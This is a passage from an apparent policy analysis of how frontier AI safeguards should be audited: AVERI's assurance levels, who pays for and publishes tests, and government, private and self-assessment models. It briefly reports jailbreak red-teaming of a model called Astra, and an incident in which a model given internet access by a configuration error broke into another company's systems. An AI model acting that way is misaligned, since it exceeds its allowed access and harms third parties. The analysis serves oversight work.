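None of these American rules requires an outsider to examine a company's safeguards, but six companies have promised to arrange this. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The company monitors its models for risks, including cyber risks, and a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are effective, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

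This is close to how banks organise their controls, and it is sensible in principle. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. By November, according to the Associated Press, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did. The accord also leaves open the difficult question of how much the external auditor gets to see.

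### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for outside audits, tries to settle that. It comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. AVERI wants to help set standards for audits and leave the auditing to others. Under the proposal, auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and assess its practices against outside standards, examining the organisation as well as the model.

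The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. The levels don't measure the model's safety, so a dangerous model could receive a high level if its audit was very thorough.

At AAL-1, which roughly matches the best current practice, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies on the company for much of the information. At AAL-2, the auditor has deeper access to non-public information and relies less on the company's word. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AAL-4 would also be strong enough to support an international treaty, and checking would be continuous rather than limited to one point in time. AVERI proposes AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Some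 of the technology needed for the upper levels doesn't exist yet.

The four private organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards would probably count as AAL-1 at most. An auditor at AAL-2 could be expected to read the Safeguards Report, ask for the logs behind the "no qualifying jailbreak" result, and check that the tested version was the one released. At higher levels, an auditor would also need to confirm that the logs were complete, for example by recording the tests independently.

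Continuous checking suits cyber safeguards especially well because a classifier can change in an afternoon. An annual audit would probably miss a fault like the one SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Access is only useful if the auditor is free to report what it finds, and that depends largely on money and contracts. The tests discussed so far divide up roughly like this:

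| Test | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | UK taxpayers | The developer decides whether AISI gets in | AISI, for its own reports |
| US voluntary framework | US taxpayers | Federal officials, if the developer submits a model | Federal officials |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | Usually the developer | The developer | The developer publishes a summary, and the AI Office gets the full report |
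| Private red teams on Astra | Presumably OpenAI | OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | FAR.AI and its funders | FAR.AI | FAR.AI |

Publication may matter most of the three. For example, Irregular's report on Astra included a test condition that OpenAI's summary omitted. None of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded promises outside evaluators the freedom to publish, so testers who want it have to negotiate it in each contract.

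An audit can be reliable even when the company being tested pays for it. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and the system mostly works because those auditors follow common standards and can lose their licence or be sued. AI auditors don't yet have common standards or licences. An AI auditor risks very little by missing an embarrassing jailbreak, but could lose the client by reporting it.

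A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on developers. A cheaper rule would let the developer choose and pay the auditor, but require the auditor to send its full findings directly to the regulator and to publish the test's scope, its duration and the access the auditor was given. The developer could ask for redactions on security grounds, and the regulator would settle any dispute. This rule would stop the developer from suppressing the findings, though the auditor would still have an interest in pleasing its client.

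### The case for government testers

OpenAI itself argues for government testing in a policy blueprint, saying that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, cybersecurity expertise and secure computing environments. The intelligence is especially useful for judging uplift, because officials who know what a foreign hacking unit can already do can estimate how much a jailbroken Astra would add, while a private tester has to guess. Government testers also don't lose revenue when a launch is delayed.

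The main objection to government testers is that they answer to politicians. Critics told the Associated Press that the American centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The Fable 5 dispute suggests that political pressure can also favour restricting a model on unpublished evidence. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill on the subject, wants a civilian agency to do the work so that people can see and question it.

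Secrecy makes the objection hard to answer. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Unlike crash data, a published jailbreak log could help someone cause the harm being tested for, but the government could still publish a redacted summary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions. The same argument applies to a classified government score.

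In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum that companies need to know when information they volunteer to the government might become public. Without clear rules, they may volunteer less. This concern is fair, but it is also a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure.

A mandatory test would secure access but would not necessarily ensure a good evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, reviewed a proposal to make evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. CAISI has $10 million and no permanent director, so the constraint might be weak.

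### The case for private auditors

Private auditors can work for many developers in many countries. A European ministry might accept a report from an independent firm more readily than an assurance from the NSA. Firms can also hire faster than governments and pay specialists what they would earn at an AI company, and competition gives them a reason to develop better methods.

Their weakness is that the developers they audit are also their customers. Some of the remedies above would help, but few firms have the right skills, and the same ones tend to reappear. Irregular helped AISI build its hacking puzzles and tested Astra for OpenAI. It has also worked on tests for Meta, where, according to The Information as cited by Nolan, a configuration error by Irregular gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet. The model then broke into another company's systems. AISI had its own incident,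 so the problem isn't limited to private firms. Every additional auditor that receives a Critical model with its safeguards off creates another opportunity for such an incident, so an audit regime would have to set rules for the auditors' own security.

### The case for developers checking themselves

Developers know their systems best and can test them at any time and at every stage of training. OpenAI's staff got further against Astra's safeguards than the outside organisations did, and few outsiders could afford automated searches as large as OpenAI's. Self-assessment is also the only check that can keep up with safeguards that change from week to week, and even outside auditors would rely on its records.

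The objection to a company testing its own model is that the company sets the pass mark, grades the test and makes money if the model passes. This can distort the evidence even if nobody lies. For example, OpenAI left AISI's jailbreaks out of its June card for GPT-5.6.

Employees are most likely to notice when that happens. SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against certain staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Employees can also report to the Attorney General, who could then ask for the unredacted documents.
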